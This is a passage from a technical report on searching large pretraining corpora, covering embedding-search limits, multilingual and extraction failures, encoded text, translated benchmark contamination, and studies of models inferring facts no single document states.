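Embeddings capture the subject of a passage better than what it tells the reader to do. "Let the dough rest overnight" and "Never let the dough rest overnight" are likely to have similar vectors. A safety notice about a poison may therefore turn up alongside a recipe for it, as in a keyword search. In a comparison of search methods, Yoneda and colleagues describe vector search as matching "coarse topic similarity" and ignoring word order. The claim about word order is slightly overstated for models that do take it into account, but a single vector has to summarize the whole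 passage, and a small word like "never" can easily have little effect on it.

Long passages make this worse. Suppose a page has 20 sections on unrelated subjects, its vector is the average of theirs, and one section has a cosine of 0.9 with the query. If the section vectors are at right angles to each other, the whole page has a cosine of only $0.9/\sqrt{20}$, or 0.20, with the query. A page about a loosely related subject could easily rank higher. Ning and colleagues index whole pages, with a model that accepts up to 8,192 tokens, so their system is vulnerable to this problem.

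Shorter passages reduce the dilution but need more vectors, and a break between passages can separate a list of ingredients from the instructions for using them. Overlapping the passages reduces this problem but requires still more vectors.

A neighbor list also has no natural cutoff. The engine returns the 100 closest passages whether the corpus contains 100,000 relevant ones or none. No single minimum similarity would fix this, because the right value differs from query to query. Yoneda and colleagues faced the same difficulty with soft matching, and their program lowers its threshold until it has enough results. That works for finding examples, but it doesn't show where the relevant results stop.

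For the same reason, embedding search can't produce an exact count. An auditor can estimate the count by reading random samples from successive parts of the list, such as ranks 1 to 1,000 and 1,001 to 10,000, until relevant passages become rare. The estimate leaves out everything the index missed, and near-copies can distort it further by filling the top of the list. DS Serve has a setting that ranks passages lower if they are similar to ones already chosen, which makes the list more varied but unsuitable for counting.

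### Combining the methods

An auditor can start with a quick search for names and known phrases, have experts confirm a few hits, and use those documents as queries for neighbor search. A confirmed document is usually a better query than a short question, because its vector reflects how such texts are written. MinHash can then group the copies. A classifier or language model filters the remaining documents, and a person reads the ones it keeps. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's data in a similar way.

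Searches that add documents raise recall, while steps that discard them lower it. Suppose that keywords find 60% of the relevant documents, neighbor search finds half of the rest, and the classifier keeps 95% of the relevant documents it receives. Overall recall is then

$$(0.60 + 0.5 \times 0.40) \times 0.95 = 0.76.$$

Using neighbor search only to narrow down the keyword hits would save reading, but recall could never exceed 60%.

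The auditor can use newly confirmed documents as queries for another round. When several rounds in a row turn up nothing new, she has probably found most of the documents that resemble her starting set. But documents about a danger that none of her examples covered may never have ranked near the top of the search results.

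## Searching across languages

Some embedding models are trained on many languages, so they can in principle match an English question with a page in Thai. Word and string searches can't do this, and they may miss the page even when someone types the right Thai word. The table shows four causes of failure, using a search for pages about heart attacks as an example.

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| The term list lacks the language | The list has "heart attack" but not the French "crise cardiaque" |
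| The analyzer mishandles the language | The index stores a whole Thai sentence as one word |
| The word changes its form | A German page has "Herzinfarktrisiko" (heart attack risk) but never "Herzinfarkt" alone |
| The language label is wrong or incomplete | A German page ends up in the Dutch part of the corpus, or half of an English page is in German |

### Short lists and low counts

Altemir Mariñas and colleagues searched their Apertus index for obscenities in nine languages. They took their terms from the public list that C4's makers used as a filter.

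| Language | Terms in the list | Documents with a listed term (millions) | Hits for the three most common terms (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 403 | 661.6 | 251.9 |
| French | 91 | 202.5 | 189.6 |
| Italian | 168 | 18.5 | not given |
| German | 66 | 14.9 | 6.6 |
| Esperanto | 37 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Arabic | 38 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Filipino | 14 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Thai | 31 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Kabyle | 22 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

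The figure for Kabyle, a Berber language of northern Algeria, amounts to about 100 documents. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues expected languages with little text to contain less harmful content. They do contain less in total, but the count doesn't show how common obscenities are in Kabyle. The documents with a listed word would make up 5% of the Kabyle pages if the index holds 2,000 of them, but only 0.05% if it holds 200,000. For comparison, the German hits equal about 3% of the 496 million German documents in *FineWeb2*, although the index covers only part of those.

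The list may also explain the low count. Three of the 22 terms account for nearly all the hits, and the other 19 may be rare or have other spellings. Kabyle writers often type the Greek letters ε and γ in place of similar Latin letters from the standard alphabet, and an index treats these as different letters. Kabyle speakers may also do much of their swearing in French or Arabic. To find out, someone who reads Kabyle would have to check a sample of the pages the list did not match.

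Nobody is likely to have cleaned those pages beforehand. *Apertus* applied no quality or toxicity filters outside the 20 of its 1,811 languages with the most text.

The counts of chemical terms in languages other than English have a similar weakness. The paper lists those terms only in English and doesn't mention translating them, so pages that use the local names may be missing from the counts.

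### English rules for other languages

The French count looks far too high. It is 14 times the German one, and it equals more than half of the 360 million French documents in FineWeb2. Nearly all the hits come from "con", "péter" and "bitte", which are vulgar words in French. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues don't explain the figure, but their analyzer is a likely cause. It removes accents and converts capitals to lowercase, so a search for "péter" also matches every page that mentions someone called Peter.

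That can't be the whole explanation, because most French pages don't mention a Peter. The other two words are common in neighboring languages. "Bitte" is German for "please", and "con" means "with" in Spanish and Italian. The team indexed European languages together, and the paper doesn't mention restricting each search to pages in one language. If the French terms were searched for in all the languages, "con" alone could account for the total. FineWeb2 has 680 million Spanish and Italian documents, and most of them probably contain the word. Even a third of these, roughly the share that the index covers, would exceed the 190 million hits.

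Esperanto shows the same pattern. Its list is about as long as the Arabic one but has almost twice as many hits, although far fewer people write in Esperanto. One of its three most common terms, "piĉo", loses its accent and becomes "pico", the Spanish word for a beak or a mountain peak.

Another problem with the earlier index of Italian, German, Swiss German and French pages is that Altemir Marinas and colleagues used English stop-word removal and English stemming. The usual English stop list includes "not", "but" and "or". "Not" is also German for distress or emergency, "but" is French for goal, and "or" is French for gold. An ordinary search can't find any of these words. The index keeps "der" and "les", which a German or French stop list would drop. The English stemmer leaves the German "Kind" (child), "Kinder" and "Kindern" as three unrelated words.

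Thai is written without spaces between words. Elasticsearch's standard tokenizer, which the Apertus index uses, treats an unbroken run of Thai letters as a single word. A search for a Thai obscenity therefore finds it only where it stands alone, for example between quotation marks, so the true number of Thai pages with a listed word is probably well above 300,000.

The same tokenizer has the opposite effect on Chinese because it treats every character as a separate word. A phrase search for 中国 (China) also finds 发展中国家 (developing country), where the same two characters belong to different words.

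A string index that works on bytes, such as infini-gram mini, avoids the Thai problem because it doesn't split the text. But it makes the same mistake with the Chinese phrase.

Elasticsearch also has built-in analyzers for a few dozen languages, including German, French and Thai. Using them requires knowing the language of each document.

### Words that change form

German writes compounds as one word, so a word search for "Herzinfarkt" misses "Herzinfarktrisiko". Infini-gram mini finds it, but its searches are case-sensitive, so the same query misses "Hinterwandherzinfarkt", a heart attack in the back wall of the heart. Searching for "erzinfarkt", without the first letter, finds all three words.

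Word endings cause more trouble in languages that have many of them. In Finnish, "katu" is a street and "kadulla" means "on the street". Adding the ending also changes the "t" to a "d", so the two forms are identical only up to the second letter.

A lemmatizer replaces each word with its dictionary form, so that a search for "katu" also finds "kadulla". It needs a dictionary or a trained model for the language, and it has to process the entire corpus before indexing. Someone who has only a finished index can instead list the word's forms in the query and join them with OR.

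Soft matching also helps, because different forms of a word tend to have similar vectors. SoftMatcha 2 works in seven languages, but Yoneda and colleagues tested it on corpora of very different sizes:

| Language | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|
| English | 1,375 |
| Japanese | 169 |
| Chinese | 38 |
| German | 1.1 |
| Italian | 1.1 |
| Russian | 1.0 |
| French | 1.0 |

In Japanese and Chinese, 95% of searches took less than 0.4 seconds, so the method also works for languages written without spaces. The German corpus is tiny compared with the 262 billion German words in FineWeb2, so it could easily lack a rare term. Each language has its own word vectors, so the program can match "medal" with "medals" but not with the German "Medaille".

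### Wrong labels and mixed pages

Corpus builders use language identification programs to sort web pages by language. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) reports that these programs are less accurate on web text than the usual tests suggest. The researchers recruited more than eighty volunteers to label lines of web text in 109 languages and dialects, then compared eight popular programs on this test set and five others. None of the programs did well on every kind of text.

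One reason is that the programs learned many smaller languages mostly from religious texts, such as Bible translations. GlotLID, the program behind FineWeb2's labels, tends to favor religious text when sorting web pages. If that happened with Kabyle, the Kabyle part of the corpus would contain more scripture and less swearing than Kabyle websites do, which may also help explain the low count.

The new test may still overestimate accuracy. To find enough text in rare languages, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used existing programs to choose the pages that volunteers would label, so a Kabyle page that no program recognized as Kabyle would not have reached a volunteer.

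People don't always agree on the labels either. Two or more volunteers labeled the same line in 67,625 cases, and their labels differed in 3.2% of these. More than half of the disagreements were between two kinds of Arabic. Others involved English phrases from website templates, such as "Post a Comment", which volunteers had also marked as Indonesian, Vietnamese or Swahili, probably by selecting a whole page at once.

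Pages in other languages often contain stray English, and English pages can contain stray text in other languages. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) traced the foreign-language skills of supposedly single-language models to foreign text in their training data. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) cites their work and checks for such text in the Goldfish corpora, a collection of single-language training sets. In samples of 5,000 lines for each of nine languages, at most 0.1% of the lines were clearly English.

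That is about a megabyte in the largest of these corpora, which hold 1,000 megabytes each. The paper argues that this is too little to explain what the models can do across languages. But if the same share, 0.1%, of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens were in other languages, that would be 15 billion tokens, about three times the length of the English Wikipedia. An auditor who searched FineWeb only in English would miss all of it.

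Restricting a German search to pages labeled German misses mislabeled and mixed-language pages, but searching everything also returns pages where the same spelling has a different meaning in another language, as with "con" and "bitte". For long, distinctive terms, it is better to ignore the labels because these terms rarely mean something else in another language, while short words need the restriction.

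### What models learn from translations

This matters mainly because models also use what they learned in Thai when writing in other languages.

In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with test questions. They used a language model to translate three English benchmarks into Chinese, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean and Spanish. They then trained two models further on the translations, one benchmark and one language at a time, until the models had largely memorized them, and tested each model on the original English questions. The table gives the scores in percent.

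| Model and benchmark | Before | Trained on the English questions | Trained on a translation (lowest to highest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B, MMLU (exam questions) | 63.8 | 98.0 | 65.3 (German) to 80.6 (Spanish) |
| LLaMA3-8B, ARC-Challenge (school science) | 60.8 | 91.6 | 46.2 (Korean) to 79.9 (Italian) |
| LLaMA3-8B, MathQA (mathematics) | 42.0 | 97.8 | 81.7 (Korean) to 95.1 (French) |
| Qwen1.5-7B, MMLU | 60.1 | 97.9 | 62.0 (Korean) to 77.5 (Spanish) |
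| Qwen1.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 64.2 | 97.0 | 52.6 (Korean) to 84.0 (Chinese) |
| Qwen1.5-7B, MathQA | 39.0 | 95.6 | 77.0 (Japanese) to 90.4 (French) |

The effect was largest in mathematics, probably in part because numbers stay the same in translation. On MMLU, every translation raised the score, by 1 to 17 points. On ARC-Challenge, half of the translations lowered the score, and Yao and colleagues suspect that poor translations were the cause. European languages generally had a stronger effect than Asian ones, perhaps because they share more word pieces with English.

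Yao and colleagues also tried three methods of detecting memorized test questions from a model's behavior. One flagged only 1 of 42 cases with translated questions, fewer than the two expected by chance at its 5% threshold. The other two didn't pick out the translated cases. A corpus search for the English questions would also miss the translations.

In a later experiment, *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) trained four models on English questions plus varying amounts of the MMLU test in Arabic. When the whole test was included, all four models' English scores rose, by between 3 points (Qwen3-1.7B) and 11 points (Mistral-7B). But the models trained on more Arabic also had more training in total, as Abbas and colleagues acknowledge, so part of the gain may come from extra training on multiple-choice questions. One of the models began at 22%,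 below the 25% expected from guessing.

The team also proposed a new warning sign, the rate at which a model gives the same answer in English, Arabic and French. For Qwen3-1.7B, this rate rose from 9% to 80% with half of the Arabic test in the training data. For Mistral-7B, which gained the most on the exam, it rose only from 24% to 31%, so the method can miss serious cases.

Both experiments trained models on test questions deliberately and intensively, so they provide little evidence of how often translations affect models by accident. They also used exam questions rather than dangerous knowledge. Still, they show that a model may have learned content from another language even when an English search for it finds nothing.

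The problem also occurs with tests translated from English into smaller languages. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) reviews a collection of multilingual tests in which 36% of languages appear in only one dataset and 56% of dataset-language pairs rely on translated content. If the English original of a translated test is in a training corpus, a search for the translated questions won't find it.

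### Translated term lists

Translating the search terms is the simplest remedy, and it works with any existing index, but it is slow for long lists. The keyword list of O'Brien and colleagues has 6,178 terms. At one minute per term, translating it into 20 languages would take about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work, and would still leave out most of the languages in FineWeb2.

A dictionary or translation program can draft the translated search terms, but a speaker of the language has to check them. For example, the German word for poison is "Gift", which also matches the English word "gift" in an index that ignores capitalization. A speaker can also add slang, other spellings and inflected forms.

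Latin species names and the names of people, products and companies often stay the same across languages that use the Latin alphabet, so an auditor can search for these first without translating them. The auditor can then read the hits to find other terms that writers in that language use for the same subject.

### Multilingual embeddings

A multilingual embedding model gives similar vectors to a sentence and its translation, so one English query can find pages in many languages without a term list. Inflection and compound words matter less because the model compares whole passages.

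Language coverage is again the weak point. *FineWeb2-embedded*, from the EPFL Machine Learning and Optimization Laboratory, provides precomputed vectors for text in 20 languages, and the text and vectors together take up 28.3 terabytes. This saves an auditor a lot of computation for Russian, Chinese or German, but the dataset has no vectors for Kabyle. Someone could compute them, but an embedding model trained on little Kabyle text will probably produce poor vectors for Kabyle pages.

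Poor results are also hard to notice, because a neighbor search always returns something. If the model handles Thai badly, English pages may fill the top 100 while relevant Thai pages rank far below them. Searching each language separately prevents this if the pages' language labels are correct.

An auditor should therefore measure recall in each language before relying on the search. She could take 200 harmless English passages on subjects similar to her own, have speakers translate them into Thai, and add the translations to the index. If she then uses each English original as a query, and 160 of the translations appear in the top 100 results for their originals, recall for such passages is about 80%, give or take 6 points. Careful translations are easier to find than ordinary web pages, so recall for ordinary pages is likely to be lower.

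### Translating the text instead

An auditor can also machine-translate the hits. This takes little compute, since it involves thousands of documents instead of billions, and it lets one expert judge pages in many languages. It improves precision but not recall, because it can't add pages that the search missed.

Translating the whole corpus into English also helps recall. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Releases FineTranslations, a Trillion-Token Multilingual Parallel Text Dataset* (2026) reports that Hugging Face has done this for part of FineWeb2, using the language model Gemma3 27B to translate pages from more than 500 languages. Anyone who indexes the translations can search all of them with one English term list and one analyzer. But the dataset has only about a trillion tokens, so it must leave out most of FineWeb2, whose twelve largest languages alone contain 2.7 trillion words.

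Translation also introduces errors. A model may choose the wrong English name for a rare substance, translate slang literally, or soften an obscenity, so an exact search for the usual English term misses the page. These errors are probably most common in languages with little text, where the other remedies also work least well.

Developers also translate in the other direction to produce more training text. *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* describes a 1.7-trillion-token version of FineWeb-Edu in nine languages. *Trillion-Token Multi-Parallel Pre-Training Data Translated Across 36 Languages* describes a larger collection, MultiSynt/MT, with about 4.8 trillion tokens translated from 100 billion tokens of English web text. A dangerous page or test question in the English source could then reach a model in 36 more languages.

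*MultiSynt/MT* (2026) searched its English documents for benchmark questions before translating them, because a check for shared text can miss translated questions. The search looked for matching runs of 8 to 13 tokens. Models trained with and without the flagged documents showed no consistent difference. If a translated corpus records the source of each translation, an auditor can also search the English once and remove each matching page along with all its translations.

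## Encoded text, formulas, code and damaged extraction

An index contains the text that an extraction program took from a page, which can differ from what a reader sees. A search with the right words in the right language may therefore find nothing. Formulas, program code and encoded files are hard to find even when extraction works, because the same content can be written in many ways.

### What extraction does to a page

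An HTML page usually contains its text in reading order. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025), a post about building a 3-trillion-token corpus from PDFs, describes a PDF as a series of commands that each draw a character, a line or an image at some position on the page. The extraction program therefore has to guess which characters form a word and which line of text comes next.

| On the page | What the index may contain | Search that fails |
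|---|---|---|
| "hydro-" at the end of a line, "gen" on the next | hydro- gen | hydrogen |
| "final", printed with a joined "fi" | ﬁnal, with a single character for "fi" | final |
| "modern" in a blurred scan | modem | modern |
| 10⁵ | 105 | 10⁵ |
| "café", decoded with the wrong character set | cafÃ© | café |
| a photograph of a notice | nothing | any word on the notice |

Rejoining hyphenated words isn't always safe. If a line ends in "re-" and the next begins with "sign", the word could be "resign" or "re-sign".

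A program that reads straight across a two-column page joins words from unrelated sentences. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces the meaningless term "vegetative electron microscopy" to two scanned papers from the 1950s, where the scanning software joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the other. The term later appeared in Iranian papers, apparently because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot. Joining columns also splits real sentences, which an exact search then misses.

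Tables cause similar trouble. Suppose a table lists the boiling points of ethanol (78 °C) and water (100 °C). A search for "Ethanol 78" succeeds if the extraction program reads the table by row, producing "Ethanol 78 Water 100", but fails if it reads by column, producing "Ethanol Water 78 100".

*Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) compared three programs that corpus builders use to extract text from web pages. jusText generally dropped tables and often dropped blocks of code. Trafilatura, which FineWeb's makers used, lost the contents of some table cells and removed line breaks and indentation from code. Resiliparse, which was used for DCLM-baseline, kept more but sometimes merged columns. When all three versions of the same pages were run through DCLM-baseline's filters, 61% of the pages that survived did so in only one version. A page may therefore be missing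 from a corpus only because of the extractor its builders chose.

Common Crawl's size limit damages PDFs much more than web pages. *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* (Foppiano, 2026) studied 7.9 million PDFs from a 2021 crawl, when the limit was 1 MiB. The crawler had truncated 23% of the files, but these were mostly long documents and held 63% of the text. A program can't simply read a truncated PDF up to the cut, because a PDF normally lists the locations of its pages at the end. One common program recovered 11.4% of the text in the truncated files, and another recovered 1.4%. The first program opened nearly all the files but got no text from 72% of them, so counting successfully opened files would hide most of the loss. Under the current 5 MiB limit, truncated files would still hold 30% of the text.

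### How common the damage is

The available estimates use different units, so they can't be combined into a single figure. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026) counted documents with headings, list markers and similar markup in open corpora. Freeburg kept no records of most of the original counts, but repeated several of them. *FinerWeb-10BT* (Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter, 2025) used a language model to label 328,472 lines from FineWeb.

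*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents a corpus of Polish texts from before 1918, used simple rules to find damaged words, such as those with a digit or a capital letter in the middle. The rules flagged 1.83% of the words in scanned texts and 0.26% in transcribed ones. The difference, 1.57 percentage points, is an estimate of the damage from scanning.

| Text | Measure | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
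| C4 | documents with structural markup | 4.0% | Freeburg |
| FineWeb | documents with structural markup | 21.5% | Freeburg |
| PDFs in Dolma 3, transcribed by a vision model | documents with structural markup | 74.0% (69.3% when repeated) | Freeburg |
| FineWeb | lines with formatting, style problems or errors | 4.0% | Henriksson and colleagues |
| FineWeb | lines of technical specifications and metadata | 1.0% | Henriksson and colleagues |
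| Scanned Polish texts | damaged words | 1.57% | *Wieszcz-XIX* |
| PDFs from the 2021 crawl | files that yield no text without image recognition | 8.1% | Foppiano |
| Apertus index | tokens from a code dataset | 2.7% | Altemir Mariñas and colleagues |

If scanning errors affected words independently, about one ten-word phrase in seven would contain a damaged word. The true rate is probably higher, because the rules can't detect an error that produces a normal-looking word, such as "modem" for "modern".

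Structural markup interferes less with searches because most of it is at the start of a line. Punctuation differences can matter more. Freeburg compared two electronic editions of *Moby-Dick*, one of which has 1,714 double hyphens in place of dashes. An exact search for a sentence with a dash finds it in only one edition.

The code figure leaves out code on ordinary web pages. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) notes that source code ends up in English corpora because it contains English words.

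### Molecules, sequences, numbers and programs

SMILES is a notation that describes a molecule in a line of text. Ethanol can be written as CCO or OCC, depending on which end of the molecule the writer starts from. (C stands for carbon and O for oxygen, and the notation leaves out most hydrogen atoms.) An exact search for one version misses the other. A search for CCO also matches part of CCOC(C)=O, which is ethyl acetate, a different compound. Searching for ethanol's ordinary formula, C₂H₆O, can also return text about dimethyl ether, which has the same formula.

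For a query to match both versions, the indexer has to convert them to a canonical form, a single agreed spelling, before building the index. The search engine then converts the query in the same way.

| Content | Two versions | Canonical form | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethanol | CCO and OCC | CCO, after software orders the atoms by fixed rules | programs may use different rules |
| A piece of DNA | GATTACA and TGTAATC | GATTACA, the first in alphabetical order | the piece may be part of a longer sequence |
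| A distance | 5 km and 3.1 miles | 5,000 m and 4,989 m | rounding, so the search needs a range |
| A line of code | `total = price * count` and `t = p * n` | `v1 = v2 * v3` | `area = width * height` also matches |

The same DNA molecule can be written as two different sequences, because DNA has two strands that run in opposite directions, with A paired with T and C with G. Swapping each letter of GATTACA for its partner and reversing the result gives the other sequence, TGTAATC, called its reverse complement. Converting each whole sequence to a canonical form doesn't help with finding a short piece inside it, so the indexer would have to convert every run of a fixed length to its canonical form. Searching for both versions is simpler. Some databases also print sequences in blocks of ten letters with line numbers, so the indexer has to remove the spaces and numbers.

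Mathematical formulas vary as well. One half can be 1/2, 0.5, ½ or `\frac{1}{2}` in LaTeX, a typesetting language.

Code is the hardest case. Renaming variables consistently would fix OLMoTrace's problem with renamed variables, but two programs can also reach the same result by different steps, and no general procedure can determine whether any two programs do the same thing.

### Encoded text and look-alike letters

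Base64 represents any file with 64 ordinary symbols. Web pages and e-mails use it to embed images and attachments, and some of this encoded data remains in the extracted text. Base64 writes each group of three bytes as four symbols, so a word's encoding depends on where in a group the word starts.

| Text | In Base64 |
|---|---|
| bridge | `YnJpZGdl` |
| a bridge | `YSBicmlkZ2U=` |
| old bridge | `b2xkIGJyaWRnZQ==` |

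No two of these strings share any pair of adjacent symbols. A searcher would need three different fragments to find "bridge", and three more for "Bridge".

Published measurements of the amount of encoded text in corpora are hard to find. *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a review of data problems in models that write code, lists unparsed Base64 as a kind of low-value training text. Simple filters can easily miss it. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* flags documents with too few letters relative to other characters, but 52 of the 64 Base64 symbols are letters, so a long encoded block would probably pass. *GlotCC* (2024) instead trains the language identification program GlotLID to recognize several kinds of noise as if they were languages. The noise includes wrongly decoded text, binary files and text with a space after every letter.

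Letters that look alike can also prevent a match. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" are identical in most fonts but have different codes, and someone who switches between keyboards may mix them without noticing. Web authors insert soft hyphens, which are invisible unless a word breaks at the end of a line. An exact search treats a word with a soft hyphen as a different string.

The three kinds of index handle such content differently:

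| Search | Word index | Token index | Byte index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATTACA inside a longer sequence | misses it, because the whole sequence counts as one word | finds it only if the token boundaries agree | finds it |
| `x += 1` | also returns `x - 1`, because the analyzer drops the symbols | finds it if the token boundaries agree | finds it, but not `x+=1` |
| a fragment of a Base64 block | usually misses it | usually misses it | finds it, unless a line break interrupts it |
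| a word with one Cyrillic letter | misses it | misses it | misses it |

A byte index is the best choice for sequences and encoded blocks. Xu and colleagues say they index bytes partly because it allows more flexible queries. But their index is case-sensitive, so a search for GATTACA misses a database entry with the sequence in lower case.

### How well models learn from such text

Models evidently learn from damaged text, so it matters when a search misses it. Snoswell and colleagues gave several models passages from the 1950s papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy", while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. They think Common Crawl is the most likely source, although they couldn't check the closed training data.

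Models can also learn from flattened tables. Li and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on a mixture in which a fifth of the data came from pages with tables. The model trained on text extracted with resiliparse, which separates table cells only by spaces, scored 11.9% on questions about Wikipedia tables. The models trained on text from trafilatura and jusText scored 3.7% and 1.6%, and a model trained without the extra table pages scored 1.1%. The resiliparse model did best even when the tables in the test were in other formats.

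Training on code that has lost its layout seems to do little harm. After further training on a mixture that included web pages with code, a model scored 25.0% on programming tasks when the pages were extracted with resiliparse and 24.0% with trafilatura. The trafilatura version did slightly better on Python tasks, although indentation is part of the language. Both models had also trained on properly formatted code, which may have compensated for the damage.

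Freeburg found that changing the symbols that mark headings had no measurable effect on how well five models predicted the text that followed, but deleting the headings made that text harder to predict. Models can therefore treat two notations as equivalent even though an exact search for one would miss the other.

In all of these tests, most of the words survived. They provide little evidence of what models learn from Base64 blocks during pretraining.

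### Repairing text before indexing

Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to each character, has several sets of rules for normalizing text. One set replaces the joined "ﬁ" with two ordinary letters. Applying it takes one pass over the corpus and little computation compared with building the index, but it also turns 10⁵ into 105. It does not replace Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones. For those, the Unicode Consortium publishes a list of look-alikes that a program can use to replace similar characters with the same one. The list also includes "m" and "rn" as look-alikes, so "modem" and "modern" become the same word. An auditor should therefore index both the original and the normalized text.

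A program has to find Base64 before decoding it, but many ordinary words are also valid Base64. For example, "internationalization" decodes to 15 bytes of gibberish. The program can decode every long string that could be Base64 and keep only the results that look like text. Since most Base64 blocks presumably contain images, the decoded text should take up little space. But each encoding needs its own decoder, so searches will still miss text in formats the programmer didn't consider.

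Molecules are also harder to recognize than to convert. The "CC" in an e-mail header is valid SMILES for ethane, so a program has to use the surrounding text to tell the two apart. DNA is easier to recognize, because long runs of only A, C, G and T are rare in other text. Once a program has collected the molecules and DNA sequences, chemical databases can find every molecule that contains a given structure, and sequence search programs such as BLAST can find inexact matches on both strands. These tools would search only a small part of the corpus, so most of the extra computation would probably go into scanning the text for candidates.

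Better extraction is the remedy that needs the most computation. In Hugging Face's tests, the fastest PDF parser took 0.0043 seconds per page on a CPU. Docling, which also analyzes the page layout, took 1.39 seconds after optimization, about 320 times as long. Scanned pages need optical character recognition (OCR), which reads text from images. For this, the team used a vision-language model that read about five pages a second on an H100 graphics processor.

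According to Foppiano, the FinePDFs pipeline sent 369 million of 1.29 billion files to OCR. If those files averaged eight pages each, OCR would take about 160,000 processor-hours. The PDF Association, an industry group, objects that Hugging Face doesn't mention PDF tags, which describe a document's structure, or the information in metadata, annotations and embedded files. Where these exist, they could make extraction more accurate without OCR.

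OCR with a language model introduces errors that are harder to notice than garbled letters. Hugging Face warns that such models sometimes invent names, tables or whole pages. They also often modernize old letters such as the long s (ſ), according to Plushcap's summary of a later Hugging Face test. This helps searches in modern spelling, but the index no longer matches the printed page.

The only real remedy for truncated files is to download them again. Hugging Face tried this with 303 million PDFs but obtained only 137 million usable files, partly because many of the old links no longer worked.

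A repaired corpus can also mislead an auditor who is studying a particular model. If the model was trained on the damaged version, a hit that appears only after the repair doesn't show that the model could have learned the passage from that page.

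## Knowledge that no single document states

Repairing or translating a corpus doesn't help an auditor find a fact that none of its documents states. A model may still learn the fact, because other text can imply it.

| What the corpus contains | Example | What a search can find |
|---|---|---|
| separate facts that together imply a conclusion | a ferry timetable and a museum's opening hours | each fact, but not the conclusion |
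| many examples of one pattern | thousands of distances from an unnamed city | the examples, if they share a name or a format |
| a regularity with no readable meaning | lists of numbers written by a model that loves cats | only the numbers |

### Facts in separate documents

Take a corpus of two documents about an invented island:

1. The ferry to Skarn runs only on Mondays.
2. The museum on Skarn is closed on Mondays.

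Together they imply that nobody can visit the museum on a day trip by ferry.

| Search | Result |
|---|---|
| "ferry to Skarn" | document 1 |
| "closed on Mondays" | document 2 |
| ferry AND museum | nothing |
| "museum on a day trip" | nothing |
| Skarn AND Mondays | both documents, as separate hits |

The last search returns everything needed, but the searcher still has to draw the conclusion herself. In a corpus of billions of pages, she would have no reason to read these two documents together.

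Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, uses "out-of-context reasoning" for cases where a model, without writing out the steps, reaches a conclusion that no single document states. His example is a question about who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. To answer "Camilo José Cela" immediately, a model has to combine her birth year, 1989, with the list of winners.

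Early models were bad at using knowledge that no single document states. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) trained models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, one of which, Pangolin, always answers in German. They then asked the models to reply as Pangolin, using prompts that didn't mention German. After training on 300 identical copies of each description, GPT-3 did the right task at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training, a difference the team attributes to noise. With 300 paraphrases, it succeeded 17% of the time. Removing exact duplicates from a corpus would therefore leave the paraphrases, from which the model learned most.

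In a harder version, the question named only the company that made the chatbot. Some documents linked the company to Pangolin, and others linked Pangolin to German. The best model scored 9%. A search for the company's name would have missed the documents linking Pangolin to German, because they never mention the company.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *The Two-Hop Curse*, found that newer models also failed to combine two invented facts unless they could write out the step in between. But models seem to combine facts from pretraining more easily than facts taught to them later. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested models on facts they already knew, with questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-step questions, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. On three-step questions the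 scores were 3.9% and 34%, and on four-step questions every model was at or near chance. (Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns off its reasoning. Greenblatt counted any answer that came with visible reasoning as wrong, but says there is a small chance that some reasoning stayed hidden.)

These tests understate what models can do in ordinary use, because most current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If both facts about Skarn are in the training data, an auditor should assume that a current model can infer what follows from them when asked the right question.

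### Patterns across many examples

A corpus can also imply a fact that no two or three of its documents would establish. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) used harmless facts to test whether a model could reconstruct a dangerous fact that a developer had removed from its training data, based on hints in the remaining documents.

In one task, researchers gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos code names such as "City 50337". They trained GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving its distance or direction from a known city at least 2,000 kilometers away. No single statement identified the city. When they asked for the real name, the model gave the right one 56% of the time.

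A model might answer "Paris" regardless of what it had learned, so the team also measured how often it gave each city's name for the wrong code. It gave the name much more often for the right code. The team also tried putting up to 200 of the statements in the question instead of training on them, and GPT-3.5 essentially failed. So it had probably worked out the cities during training, rather than by recalling individual distances when asked.

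| Task | Training examples | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Locations | distances from code-named cities | names the right city 56% of the time |
| Coins | single flips of biased coins | in 22 of 24 models, the answers showed whether the coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time |
| Functions | inputs and outputs of 19 functions, such as $x+14$ | writes a correct definition for most of the simple ones |
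| Mixture of functions | outputs of two functions, with no names given | better than the baseline, but poor |
| Parity | whether sums of hidden zeros and ones are odd or even | gives the correct values 80% probability on average |

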